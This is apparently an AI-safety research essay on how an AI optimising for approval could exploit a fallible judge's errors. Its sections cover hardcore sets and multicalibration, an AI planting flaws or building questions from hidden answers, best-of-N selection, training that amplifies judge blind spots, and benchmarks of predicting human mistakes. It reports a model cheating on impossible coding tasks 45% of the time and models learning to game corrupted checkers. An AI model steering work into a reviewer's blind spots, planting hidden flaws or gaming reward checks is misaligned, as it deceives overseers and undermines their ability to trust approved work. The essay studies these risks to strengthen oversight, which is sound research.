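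So an overseer who fails to predict the errors with a model as large as the AI can't even conclude that a hardcore set exists for that AI. In the worst case, predictors thousands of times larger would also have to fail.

### The recognisable tenth

If no program, even in the larger class, can predict the errors of the judge who is wrong on 5% of questions better than always guessing "no error", then δ is 5% and the hardcore set contains 10% of the questions. Since C includes the tests that always answer "error" and always answer "no error", errors must make up almost exactly half of the set. That is about 5% of all questions, so the set contains nearly every error the judge makes. The rest of the set is about as many correct verdicts, which no test in C can separate from the errors.

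On these questions the judge's verdict is no more accurate than a coin toss. An AI that could recognise them would raise the judge's error rate from 5% to 50%, and the lemma doesn't rule this out.

Two hypothetical judges are each wrong on 4.9% of questions. The first judge's errors fall at random over all questions. The second judge makes errors only on insurance law, which makes up a tenth of the questions, and is wrong on a random 49% of those. Always guessing "no error" is the best anyone can do at predicting the second judge's individual errors, because that guess is right 51% of the time even on insurance law. Both judges therefore have the same δ, 4.9%, and a hardcore set of the same density, 9.8%.

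The first judge's hardcore set is spread evenly, making up about 9.8% of any large group of questions that C can pick out, so an AI gains nothing by steering towards insurance law. The second judge's hardcore set consists only of insurance questions and includes 98% of them, so the same steering raises the error rate from 4.9% to 49%.

A line of algebra shows why prediction misses this. For any test c that answers 1 for "error" and 0 for "no error",

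Pr[c(x) = e(x)] = 1 − ε + E[c(x)(2e(x) − 1)]

Among the questions that c picks out, the last term counts +1 for each one the judge gets wrong and −1 for each one the judge gets right. It is positive only if the judge is wrong on more than half of them. So no test in C beats always guessing "no error" exactly when no test in C picks out a group in which the judge is wrong more than half the time. For a judge with a 5% error rate, that permits recognisable groups with error rates nearly ten times the average. If no test in C could distinguish the errors from coin tosses with a 5% chance of error, the selection bound would keep the error rate in every large group close to 5%.

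Unpredictable errors deter an AI that loses as much from a rejection as it gains from an approval, because it needs a better than even chance of approval. An AI that can try again after a rejection would accept a 49% chance.

*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024) uses a similar example, a function that equals 1 on a random three quarters of the inputs whose first bit is 0 and on all inputs whose first bit is 1. Even exponentially large circuits can hardly predict it better than by always guessing 1, but reading the first bit is enough to tell which half of the inputs contains all the 0s. If 1 stands for a correct verdict, the judge is wrong on 25% of the questions in that half and on none in the other.

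A judge is protected if no test in C can tell the questions the judge gets wrong from those the judge gets right, which is a stronger condition. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan show that this is equivalent to e looking like coin tosses with a fixed rate, except that a tolerance of α becomes α/(ε(1 − ε)). If α = 0.001 and the error rate ε is 4.9%, the share of errors that any test in C picks out must be within 2.1 percentage points of the share of correct verdicts it picks out. The first judge meets this condition, but the second does not, because a test for insurance law picks out 100% of the errors and about 5% of the correct verdicts.

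### A hardcore set in every group

Multicalibration supplies what the hardcore lemma lacks. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan use it to prove a stronger lemma that makes no assumption about how hard e is. For any e, there is a way to sort the questions into O(1/α) pieces, using O(1/α²) tests from C, such that every piece above some minimum size has its own hardcore set. If the judge's error rate in a piece is v, and b is the smaller of v and 1 − v, that set makes up a share 2b of the piece. No test in C predicts e correctly on it with a probability above

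1/2 + α/(2b(1 − b))

where α is now the tolerance within the piece.

Each piece corresponds to one value of the multicalibrated predictor, so the pieces group questions by error rate rather than by topic. A hundred topics on which the judge is wrong 24% of the time can share one piece. This keeps the sorting rule simple, whereas an earlier lemma of this kind, by Reingold, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008), needed a rule whose size grew exponentially as the tolerance shrank.

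If the pieces are the three types of program and α is 0.001, the lemma gives the following for the judge who reviews a million programs.

| Type of program | Error rate | Share of the group in its hardcore set | Programs in the hardcore set | Best possible prediction there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | 40% | 80% | 40,000 | 50.2% |
| Time zones | 24% | 48% | 24,000 | 50.3% |
| All others | 2% | 4% | 36,000 | 52.6% |

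The three sets together contain 100,000 programs, and the judge wrongly approved half of them. This agrees with the original lemma. No group has an error rate above 50%, so "no error" is the best guess in every group, δ is 5%, and the hardcore set has a density of 10%. The original lemma would give the same 10% if the errors were spread evenly. The stronger version shows that the judge is no better than a coin toss on most of the concurrent programs, but on only a few of the ordinary ones.

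The error rate is 50% in the hardcore set of the concurrent programs, but a bounded AI can't pick that set out. This is because multicalibration keeps the error rate close to 40% in every large subgroup that C can recognise.

The last column shows that the guarantee is weakest where errors are rarest. If the judge were wrong on only 0.1% of the programs in some piece, the bound at the same tolerance would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. An overseer with a very good judge therefore needs a correspondingly small α.

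Full multicalibration is expensive, and the original lemma doesn't require it. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, compared what weaker properties provide. Multiaccuracy alone guarantees a hardcore set of density δ. Adding calibration over all questions together, along with a slightly reweighted form of multiaccuracy, raises the density to 2δ. The weights then have an explicit formula:

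w(x) = |e(x) − p(x)| / max(p(x), 1 − p(x))

Where p is below 50%, each error gets a weight of 1 and each correct verdict gets p/(1 − p). For concurrent programs, a correct verdict's weight is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so the 30,000 correct verdicts count as 20,000 and balance the 20,000 errors. An older formula, which uses |e(x) − p(x)| alone, also balances them but gives each error a weight of only 0.6. Its weights over all three groups add up to about 77,500 programs instead of 100,000.

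Building the hardcore set this way requires e to be hard for programs that combine O(1/(β²δ²)) tests from C, while the route through full multicalibration uses O(1/(β¹²δ⁶)) tests. With β at 10% and δ at 5%, 1/(β²δ²) is 40,000 and 1/(β¹²δ⁶) is about 6 × 10¹⁹. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues derived the multicalibration bound as a correction to a much lower one in the 2024 paper.

The method that needs less computation produces a single hardcore set for all questions, without guaranteeing one in each piece. The single set is enough to explain why e is hard to predict, but an overseer who wants to know whether an AI can find more errors within a group needs the local version.

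### How much noise would hide the errors?

The size of a hardcore set can also be interpreted in terms of noise. Suppose an overseer keeps a record of which verdicts were wrong and wants to corrupt it until no test in C can tell it from fair coin tosses. For each question, the overseer chooses the probability of flipping the entry between "right" and "wrong". Gopalan and colleagues call this procedure a *masking channel*. They prove that the difficulty of predicting a function equals the highest *fidelity* of any masking channel, where higher fidelity means less added noise, as long as the measures of difficulty and fidelity match.

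In the yes-or-no case, the hardcore set determines the least noise needed. The procedure keeps the entries in that set, which already look random, and replaces all the others with coin tosses. Half of the replacements will match the old entry by chance, so the procedure flips a share (1 − 2δ)/2 = 1/2 − δ of the record. If a test could predict e with a mistake rate below δ, flipping so few entries couldn't reduce it to guessing.

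The result is an odd measure of a judge's safety. If the judge is wrong on 5% of questions, hiding the record requires flipping 45% of it when nobody can predict the errors, and 50% when an AI can predict all of them. Most of that noise hides the fact that the judge is usually right, which is already known.

The total is also the same for the judge with scattered errors and the judge who is bad at insurance law: 45.1% of entries must be flipped. For scattered errors, that noise is spread evenly. For the other judge, it is 50% outside insurance law and only 1% within it, where the record already resembles coin tosses. In the million-program example, the channel flips 10% of the entries for concurrent programs, 26% for time-zone programs and 48% for the rest. An overseer should look for the places where the record needs the least noise.

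The total would be more informative if the overseer aimed for a record that looks like tosses of a coin with a 4.9% chance of "wrong" on every question, rather than a fair coin. Scattered errors already look like that, so the overseer would not have to flip any entries. For the judge who is bad at insurance law, the overseer would have to flip 8.8% of all entries (44.1% of those for insurance questions and 4.9% of the others). For errors that an AI could predict perfectly, the figure would be 9.3%. By this measure, the insurance-law judge, whose individual errors nobody can predict, is almost as exposed as a judge whose errors are completely predictable. This extends the idea, since the target in the theorems of Gopalan and colleagues is uniform noise.

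Their main advance is to handle functions with more than two values. Many judges give a grade, or choose between "accept", "revise" and "reject". With k options, there are several notions of a hardcore set instead of one, and the factor of two from the two-valued case becomes a factor that depends on which notion is used.

Even if every program in a class suitably larger than C mispredicts a judge's grades at least 40% of the time, there may be no sizeable set of questions on which all the grades look equally likely to C. For example, no such set exists if the judge uses a scale from 1 to 5 but never gives a 1. An AI that knows only this fact and guesses among the other four grades may still be wrong three quarters of the time.

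Two weaker guarantees still hold. First, there is a masking channel that makes the grades look uniformly random while leaving each one unchanged with an average probability of at least 4δ/k, which is 32% here. Second, there is a false record of grades that no test in C can distinguish from the real one, even though the two differ on at least a fraction kδ/(k − 1) of the questions, which is 50% here. With only two options and the same δ, the channel would preserve 90% of the grades and the false record would differ on 80% of the questions.

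Gopalan and colleagues also use calibration and a weighted form of multiaccuracy to build a single model of the labels that yields nearly optimal channels for many measures of noise. An overseer therefore doesn't need a separate model for each measure.

For an AI that optimizes for approval, the exact grade may hardly matter. It needs to predict whether bad work will pass. If the pass mark is 3, it can predict that a certain kind of bad work always gets a 3 or better, even when it can't predict whether the grade will be a 3 or a 5. Difficulty in predicting grades is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than difficulty in predicting errors. An overseer who grades on a scale should first convert the grades into a record of whether bad work passed, then look for groups in which bad work passes unusually often.

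## Can an AI exploit errors it cannot recognise?

The selection bound limits an AI that chooses among questions others have written. But an AI that writes programs, proofs or reports decides what the judge will see, and it may know things about its work that nobody could work out from the finished product. It can also submit many attempts and keep the ones the judge approves. In both cases, it may benefit from errors that no test in C could identify.

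### When the AI writes the questions

Suppose the AI draws questions from a distribution D of its own instead of from μ. It gains little from this under two conditions. No question may come up more than 1/τ times as often as usual, so D(x) ≤ μ(x)/τ. And C must be able to compute the reweighting w(x) = τD(x)/μ(x), which then lies between 0 and 1. If the judge's errors look to C like coin tosses that come up "wrong" with probability ε, then

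Pr[e(x) = 1 when x comes from D] = E[w(x)e(x)]/τ ≤ ε + α/τ

where E is the average over μ, as before. The equality rewrites an average over D as a weighted average over μ. The inequality is multiaccuracy with w in place of a test, since w has an average of τ. It doesn't matter that w can take fractional values. It is the average, over all thresholds between 0 and 1, of yes-or-no tests that ask whether w(x) reaches the threshold, so C only has to contain those tests.

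The selection bound is the special case in which D is μ restricted to one group. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.001, an AI that makes the questions it chooses up to 100 times more common than usual can't raise the error rate above 15%.

Statisticians use the same idea when they move a model from one population to another. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes "universal adaptability", which means that a predictor's average estimate stays nearly unbiased on any new population within a broad class, even one not known in advance. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove more general guarantees of this kind and stress that they depend on how well the class of functions can represent the ratio between the two populations. The shift in statistics is usually an accident, such as a hospital having older patients, whereas here a system that gains from the judge's mistakes chooses it.

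The limit on D is hard to meet for long pieces of work. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 words and makes each word at most 1% more likely than usual. The whole text can be as much as 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, times more likely than usual. At α = 0.001, the bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The RLHF penalty for straying from the starting model doesn't solve this, because it restrains the average logarithm of this ratio, while the bound requires a limit on the largest ratio.

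### A question built from its answer

The other condition can fail even when D is close to μ, because a program can draw questions from D without being able to compute D(x). Cryptography provides an extreme example.

A *permutation* of a set sends each item to an item of the same set, and no two items to the same place. It is *one-way* if it is easy to apply and infeasible to undo. A standard candidate is to cube a number z and keep the remainder x after dividing by N, where N is the product of two suitable primes. If N is 33, then 7 goes to 13, because 343 is 10 × 33 + 13, and 8 goes to 17. When N is this small, anyone can list all the pairs. If N has 600 digits, a computer can still compute x from z in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover z from x without the primes.

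A *hard-core bit* is a yes-or-no fact about z that is easy to compute from z but no efficient algorithm can predict from x noticeably better than a coin toss. If cubing is one-way, one such fact is whether z is odd. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that any one-way permutation has a hard-core bit after a small modification.

A judge might be wrong about question x exactly when the z behind it is odd. This judge is wrong half the time on uniformly drawn questions. No efficient test can find a large group of questions with a noticeably higher error rate, because such a test would help to guess whether z is odd. In the terms of the hardcore lemma, every question belongs to the hardcore set.

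The AI can start with an odd z, cube it to get x, and submit x. The judge is then wrong every time. The reweighting bound doesn't apply, because w(x) here equals e(x), which no efficient test can compute. If it did apply, it would limit the error rate to barely above 50%, since each of these questions comes up only twice as often as usual (τ = 1/2). Once the AI has discarded z, neither it nor a second copy that an overseer has set to watch it can recognise the error.

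The example also works with a more accurate judge. Suppose each question consists of four such numbers, and the judge is wrong only if all four hidden values are odd. The ordinary error rate is then 6.25%. At α = 0.001, the bound would cap the error rate at 7.85%, but the AI still raises it to 100%.

All this assumes that one-way permutations exist. Cryptographers generally believe they do, but proving it would also prove that P differs from NP, the central conjecture of complexity theory.

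### Do human errors have this structure?

Nobody misjudges questions according to the parity of a cube root, and there is reason to doubt that human verdicts are hard to predict in this way. A judge gets from x to H(x) in minutes or days, without any secret about how x was produced, and an AI large enough to simulate the judge could do the same. But the error is e(x) = H(x) ⊕ f(x), where f(x) is what the judge would say after unlimited careful review, so computing f has no such time limit. Errors can therefore be very hard to recognise even when the judge is simple, if the right answer is hard to find.

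A programmer who plants a bug in her own code knows it is there, though she might never have found the same bug in a colleague's code. Suppose that 10% of concurrent programs have a serious flaw, and that a reviewer approves every sound program and 40% of the flawed ones. Suppose also that an AI can recognise concurrent programs but can't find flaws in them. If it submits existing concurrent programs, the reviewer wrongly approves 4% of them. If it writes its own and plants a similar flaw in each, the reviewer wrongly approves 40%, which is ten times as many, even though the AI has learned nothing more about the reviewer. The earlier example of a million programs did not show this advantage because every program in it was already flawed.

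The programmer is still worse off than the AI with the cube roots. She knows her program has a bug, but not that the reviewer will miss it, which is why the rate is 40% and not 100%. A more patient colleague might also find it. Most real cases are probably closer to hers, with flaws easier to make than to find. The margin varies with the work and shrinks as review improves.

An overseer can respond by asking for a record of how the AI made the work. If the AI has to hand over z, the overseer can cube it, confirm that the result is x and check whether z is odd. Formally, the record becomes part of the question, so tests in C can use it. This check doesn't work for software, because an AI can plant a bug and keep an innocent-looking log. The overseer could instead reject everything that lacks positive evidence of soundness, such as a machine-checked proof, but this would also reject a good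 deal of sound work. Taking the choice of question away from the AI would also help, but this is difficult in debate, where the debaters influence which sub-question the judge sees.

### Letting the judge do the searching

A researcher who tries 20 independent analyses on data with no real effect has a 64% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test. She can get a significant result just by trying repeatedly and reporting what passes, even if she knows nothing about the test's weaknesses.

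Suppose that 1% of an AI's attempts at a hard task are correct, and that the judge approves 95% of correct attempts and 5% of incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct, and the judge approves 95 of those. The judge also approves 495 of the 9,900 incorrect attempts. So only 95 of the 590 approved attempts, or 16%, are correct.

The errors in this example can be perfectly random, so the AI does no better than it would against random errors, and in that sense it exploits nothing. But the example shows that a judge who is right 95% of the time can still approve mostly bad work. In general, if q is the share of attempts that are correct, t the share of correct attempts that the judge approves and u the share of incorrect attempts that the judge approves, then among approved attempts

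correct : incorrect = (q / (1 − q)) × (t / u)

The difficulty of the task sets the starting odds that an attempt is correct, and approval by the judge multiplies those odds by t/u, which is 19 here. The table gives the share of approved attempts that are correct.

| Attempts that are correct | Judge approves 80% of correct, 20% of incorrect | 95% and 5% | 99% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
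| 10% | 31% | 68% | 92% |
| 1% | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 9% |

On hard tasks, wrong approvals matter far more than wrong rejections. If only 1% of attempts are correct, and a judge approves 95% of correct attempts and 5% of incorrect ones, 16% of the approved attempts are correct. Approving every correct attempt would raise that share to 17%, while approving only 0.5% of incorrect attempts would raise it to 66%. To reach 90%, the judge could approve only about one incorrect attempt in 940.

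A spot check of approved work can miss the problem when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the AI makes equally many attempts at easy tasks, where 50% are correct, and at very hard ones, where 0.1% are. With the same judge, 86% of all approved work is correct, but only 2% of the approved work on hard tasks is. If the AI instead keeps trying each task until the judge approves something, half of the approved work comes from hard tasks, and only 48% of all approved work is correct.

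More attempts don't help beyond a point. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that wrong approvals cap the accuracy of this method whatever the computing budget, and that the best number of attempts is often below 10 once wrong submissions carry a cost. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula. If a system makes N attempts and submits a random one of those the judge approves, it succeeds with probability

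(qt/r) × (1 − (1 − r)^N)

where r = qt + (1 − q)u is the chance that the judge approves any one attempt. For the 1% task this gives 1% with one attempt, 7% with 10 and 16% with 100, after which it stays at 16%. With 500 attempts, the AI has almost certainly produced a correct answer, but it will usually submit a different one. Iyengar found a similar gap in real data. When a small language model made many attempts at a set of mathematics problems, at least one attempt was right on 98% of them, but choosing the most common answer gave the right one on only about 43%.

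Extra reviewers help if they err independently. If each reviewer approves 95% of correct attempts and 5% of incorrect ones, requiring a majority of three would raise the ceiling for the 1% task from 16% to 58%. But suppose that one incorrect attempt in twelve is so plausible that each reviewer approves it with probability 60%, while the other eleven fool nobody. Each reviewer still approves 5% of incorrect attempts, but a large panel voting by majority approves all the plausible ones, or 8.3%, and the ceiling falls from 16% to 11%. Iyengar proves that majority voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it raises wrong approvals by a larger factor than right ones. AI judges met that condition on one mathematics test but not on a test of graduate-level science. On the mathematics test, a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

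Choosing the attempt with the highest score is riskier still. Suppose half of all attempts are correct, but one in every 1,000 incorrect attempts is impressive enough to get 10 out of 10 from the judge, a score no correct attempt gets. A system that makes one attempt and submits it is wrong half the time, while one that makes 10,000 attempts and submits the top scorer is wrong more than 99% of the time. This is exploitation in the full sense, and the AI doesn't need to recognise any of the judge's errors, because picking the highest score is enough to find the worst ones.

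### From filtering work to training on approvals

Filtering an AI's attempts requires the judge to assess each one, and it doesn't change the AI. Training on the judge's verdicts does change the AI, so what the judge approved also affects work the judge has never seen, which can make the results much better or much worse.

If the judge's errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct, training increases the share of correct attempts. Rad and colleagues predict that incorrect answers die out whenever the judge approves a larger share of correct attempts than of incorrect ones, and this judge's margin is 90 percentage points. The 16% is consistent with that prediction, as a simplified model shows. In each round, the developers discard every rejected attempt and train the AI to reproduce the mix that remains. This multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by 19, so the share of correct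 attempts rises from 1% to 16% in the first round, then to 78% and 99% in the next two. The AI must produce some correct attempts at the start, because otherwise there are none to reinforce.

In the next example, the judge has a blind spot. At the start, 1% of attempts are correct, 1% are bad in a way the judge always approves, and 98% are bad in ordinary ways that the judge approves 4% of the time. The judge still approves 95% of correct attempts and about 5% of incorrect ones, so after one round of filtering, 16% of the approved attempts are correct, as before.

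| Round | Correct, random errors | Correct, with blind spot | Bad work in the blind spot, as a share of all attempts | As a share of all bad work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 17% | 20% |
| 2 | 78% | 44% | 49% | 86% |
| 3 | 99% | 46% | 54% | 99% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 37% | 63% | 100% |

Work that exploits the blind spot prevails because the judge approves it slightly more often than correct work. If the judge caught it 10% of the time, correct work would eventually prevail, but only after dozens of rounds. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern with their corrupted checker, which approved every correct answer. When the word "python" always earned approval, training collapsed. When it earned approval 80% of the time, training slowed badly but mostly recovered, and at 50% the model stopped using the trick.

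The AI also has to encounter the blind spot often enough to learn it. In the same study, a model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw in the checker did not harm it. Other runs rewarded three-word phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers. "Reason step by" appeared in 13% of the model's initial outputs, and the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" appeared in 6%, and the model dropped it and learned the arithmetic. Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned that the judge would approve an empty answer. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in AI judges, and the models being trained came across six of them.

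So a filter can let through any error, including one-off errors with nothing in common, but training can exploit only errors the AI can reproduce. The judges in these experiments were programs or AI models; experiments with human feedback come later.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the same process would undermine AI systems that do alignment research. Their argument doesn't require *scheming*, meaning the pursuit of a hidden goal. Training on human feedback leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers miss, and further training may make those mistakes even harder to spot. The AI might then produce a convincing but wrong assessment that its successor is safe. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here developers might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

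The weaker claim is that any process that removes visible mistakes leaves a larger proportion of hidden ones among those that remain. This is also true of peer review among human scientists, and it can happen even when the total number of mistakes falls sharply. The stronger claim is that hidden mistakes become more common. This happens when training rewards them more than the average attempt, and they last only if it rewards them at least as well as good work, as it does in the table. Bowkis and colleagues think that AI research could end up with more errors than equivalent human research, even after human review, but they argue for this rather than measure it. Most of the failures they cite are visible. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and they acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

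They also argue that two other things add to the problem. Some AI mistakes may be hard to spot because no person would make them. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. And once AI systems design the measures of safety as well as the methods, a hidden flaw in a measure affects all the work that optimises for it. They suggest two solutions, neither of which is ready. Developers could train AI on tasks that people judge well and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, but they can't confirm that it did without judging the hard tasks. Or they could break a hard task into easier parts, but some parts would still need difficult judgments.

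### What a guarantee would have to cover

Multiaccuracy with a constant predictor protects a judge against *recognisers*, programs that read a question and decide whether to use it. A guarantee against AI systems that write their own work must also cover *samplers*, programs that produce questions. It could require that for every sampler of size at most s whose output distribution D satisfies D(x) ≤ μ(x)/τ,

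Pr[e(x) = 1 when x comes from D] ≤ ε + α/τ

This is the reweighting bound without the assumption that C can compute the reweighting. The limit on D is still necessary, because without it a sampler could store one question that the judge gets wrong and output it every time, and no fallible judge would pass.

Whenever the old condition holds, the sampler condition also holds, up to a loss in size, because an AI with a test c can draw ordinary questions and discard them until c accepts one. This takes 1/τ draws on average. The example of the judge with the cube roots shows that the sampler condition can hold when the old one does not.

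Training needs a condition of its own. Let T be a procedure that starts from a given AI, collects at most m verdicts and adjusts the AI in response, and let D_T be the distribution of the work that the finished AI submits. The judge withstands a class of such procedures if, for every T in the class,

Pr[e(x) = 1 when x comes from D_T] ≤ ε + δ

where δ is the increase in errors that the overseer will accept. The finished AI is itself a sampler, so the sampler condition covers it as long as its work stays close enough to μ, but nothing in training ensures that. In another respect the sampler condition asks too much, because it counts every blind spot that some program of size s could hit, including those that training would never find. A training condition has to specify the starting AI and the number of verdicts, since both affect what training finds.

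Little theory of this kind exists. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in their field is the lack of an analysis, like the one for random errors, that covers errors a model can learn to trigger. Even a judge who met all these conditions could approve mostly bad work, as the judge with random errors does on hard tasks. To rely on approved work, an overseer therefore also needs a limit on wrong approvals that becomes stricter as correct attempts become rarer.

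## How well do current AI systems predict human mistakes and profit from them?

An AI that can predict a judge's verdict and determine the correct answer can work out where the judge will go wrong. Most experiments measure only one of these abilities, or measure neither and count how much bad work people approve. Chess experiments can measure both, because computers play far better than people and websites keep records of millions of human games.

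### Chess, where computers know the right move

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with only a few pieces left. Computers have solved these positions and stored the results in *tablebases*, which give the outcome of every move under perfect play, so researchers can identify mistakes without relying on expert opinion. Even the best players in the world sometimes make mistakes in these positions. Across several million games, the difficulty of the position was clearly a better predictor of blunders than the player's skill or the time available. If other judges are like chess players, an AI can learn a lot about where they will err by studying the questions, without knowing much about who is answering.

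McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, extended this to ordinary positions. They trained a neural network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network did better than simpler methods. They tested it on data with far more blunders than real play, because they had randomly discarded other moves until blunders made up 40% of the total.

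When mistakes are rare, a larger share of a predictor's flags are false alarms. Suppose a predictor correctly classifies 70% of blunders and 70% of other moves. If 40% of all moves are blunders, 61% of the moves it flags are blunders. That share falls to 11% if only 5% of all moves are blunders. This is still more than twice the average rate, so the errors are locatable in the sense defined earlier.

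The same researchers introduced Maia, a family of networks that predict which move a person will play. A model of this kind can also serve as an error predictor. It gives each legal move m in position x a probability P(m | x), and a chess engine identifies the blunders. The chance of a mistake is then

p(x) = Σ P(m | x), summed over the moves m that are blunders

Suppose the model gives two sound moves probabilities of 45% and 15%, and two blunders probabilities of 30% and 10%. The most likely move is sound, but the total chance of a blunder is 40%. An opponent who could steer the game either to this position or to one with a 5% chance of a blunder would have reason to choose this one.

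Researchers usually score these models only by how often the move given the highest probability is the one the person played. *Otter* (2026) reports 55.2% for its model, and *Maia-2* reports 53.3% for its own. The two figures come from different sets of games, so the gap may not mean much. A comparison within *Otter* is more informative. A version of its model given only the current position was right 47.6% of the time, so the earlier moves and the clock added almost eight points. This supports the earlier warning that anything an AI knows about the judge's circumstances has to count as part of x.

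A score of 55% may also be closer to the maximum possible than it sounds. If 60% of players choose the most common move in a position, no model given only the position can predict more than 60% of their moves. The score also depends on which positions are tested. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) tested Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from fast games, leaving out the first ten moves, which are easy to memorise, and moves played after someone had less than 30 seconds left, which are noisy. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.

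Predicting one person takes much more data. *Matilda* describes an earlier experiment in which fitting Maia to a single player raised its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 of that player's games. With about 1,000 games, the general model often did better than the personal one. At 30 moves a game, 5,000 games contain 150,000 decisions. A rater who gave 200 verdicts every working day would take about three years to make that many. An AI exploiting a pool of raters can avoid this problem by learning their shared habits from everyone's verdicts at once.

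### Do predictions hold up outside chess?

The broadest attempt to predict human choices is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than psychologists' own models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

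Critics doubt that Centaur behaves like a person in general. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people typically manage about seven. Binz and colleagues measured how well Centaur predicts choices in experiments like those it was trained on, so both results can be right. But the criticism matters for an AI that exploits a judge, because such an AI has a reason to seek out unusual questions, where a model fitted to ordinary behaviour is most likely to fail.

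Expert judgments of complicated work are harder to predict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to assess 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. For each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, an AI has to say which one a particular researcher preferred. After discussion, that researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence.

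The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues drew scores at random from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and estimated from these that other experts would agree with the labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where some other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement with the labels was 83%.

Even the 60% is uncertain. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score within about ten points of 50% most of the time, and the other 18 models all did. If all 19 had been guessing independently, the best would still have reached 60% about half the time. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But more reasoning didn't reliably help the other models, and Opus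 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the failure seems to come from the models dwelling on how well a proposal answered its research question, though both they and the researchers had been told not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This figure and its overall score imply that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

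A score far below 50% can also be useful for prediction. An AI that learned from feedback that its choices on such pairs were usually wrong could reverse them and be right on about 14 of the 18, close to the 77% estimated for human experts on the whole benchmark. With only 18 pairs, the low score may be luck, but it shows why a low score without feedback is weak evidence about what a model could learn with feedback.

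The experts' own disagreements limit what any predictor could achieve. Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched those of other researchers 53% of the time across all confidence levels, barely better than chance. Agreement was clearly higher only for strongly confident preferences after discussion, at 68%, and requiring a two-point gap in the scores raised it further. So the 92 pairs are the ones on which experts are most predictable, and most of their other preferences look close to random, at least to one another. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave. In another 17%, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal.

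Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little time to form a considered opinion.

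TASTE may offer an overseer only limited comfort, because it tests whether a model can predict an expert's preference with little or no information about that expert, while an AI in training gets feedback on thousands of verdicts. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' other preferences, the models often fell back on simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Baig and colleagues regard these rules as flawed because they want models to develop good judgment. Such rules would suit a model trying to please a particular reviewer, though in this experiment they helped some models and not others.

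TASTE also measures preferences rather than mistakes. No one knows which proposals would have led to better research, so a model that disagrees with the experts may have mispredicted their preferences or correctly judged the research. In the terms used earlier, the benchmark tests how well an AI predicts H but doesn't include f.

### Knowing the answer when the judge does not

AI does much better when judgments can be tested against results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The score depended on how much computing the experiments needed to reach a given result. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost roughly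 30 times as much.

The contrast with TASTE isn't exact, because proposing safety research and running experiments are different tasks. But it suggests that a model can know a lot about research without knowing what researchers will approve. Similarly, the mechanic in the used-car example knows that the gearbox is failing but not what the buyer will check.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and experts find mistakes in long solutions. The solutions covered medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammar. Specialists had confirmed which solutions or sentences were wrong, and in most cases had described the error. The table gives the share of errors that the best model and the human experts identified correctly, for the tasks that compared models with people.

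| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |
| Sentences about contract and evidence law | 82% | 59% |
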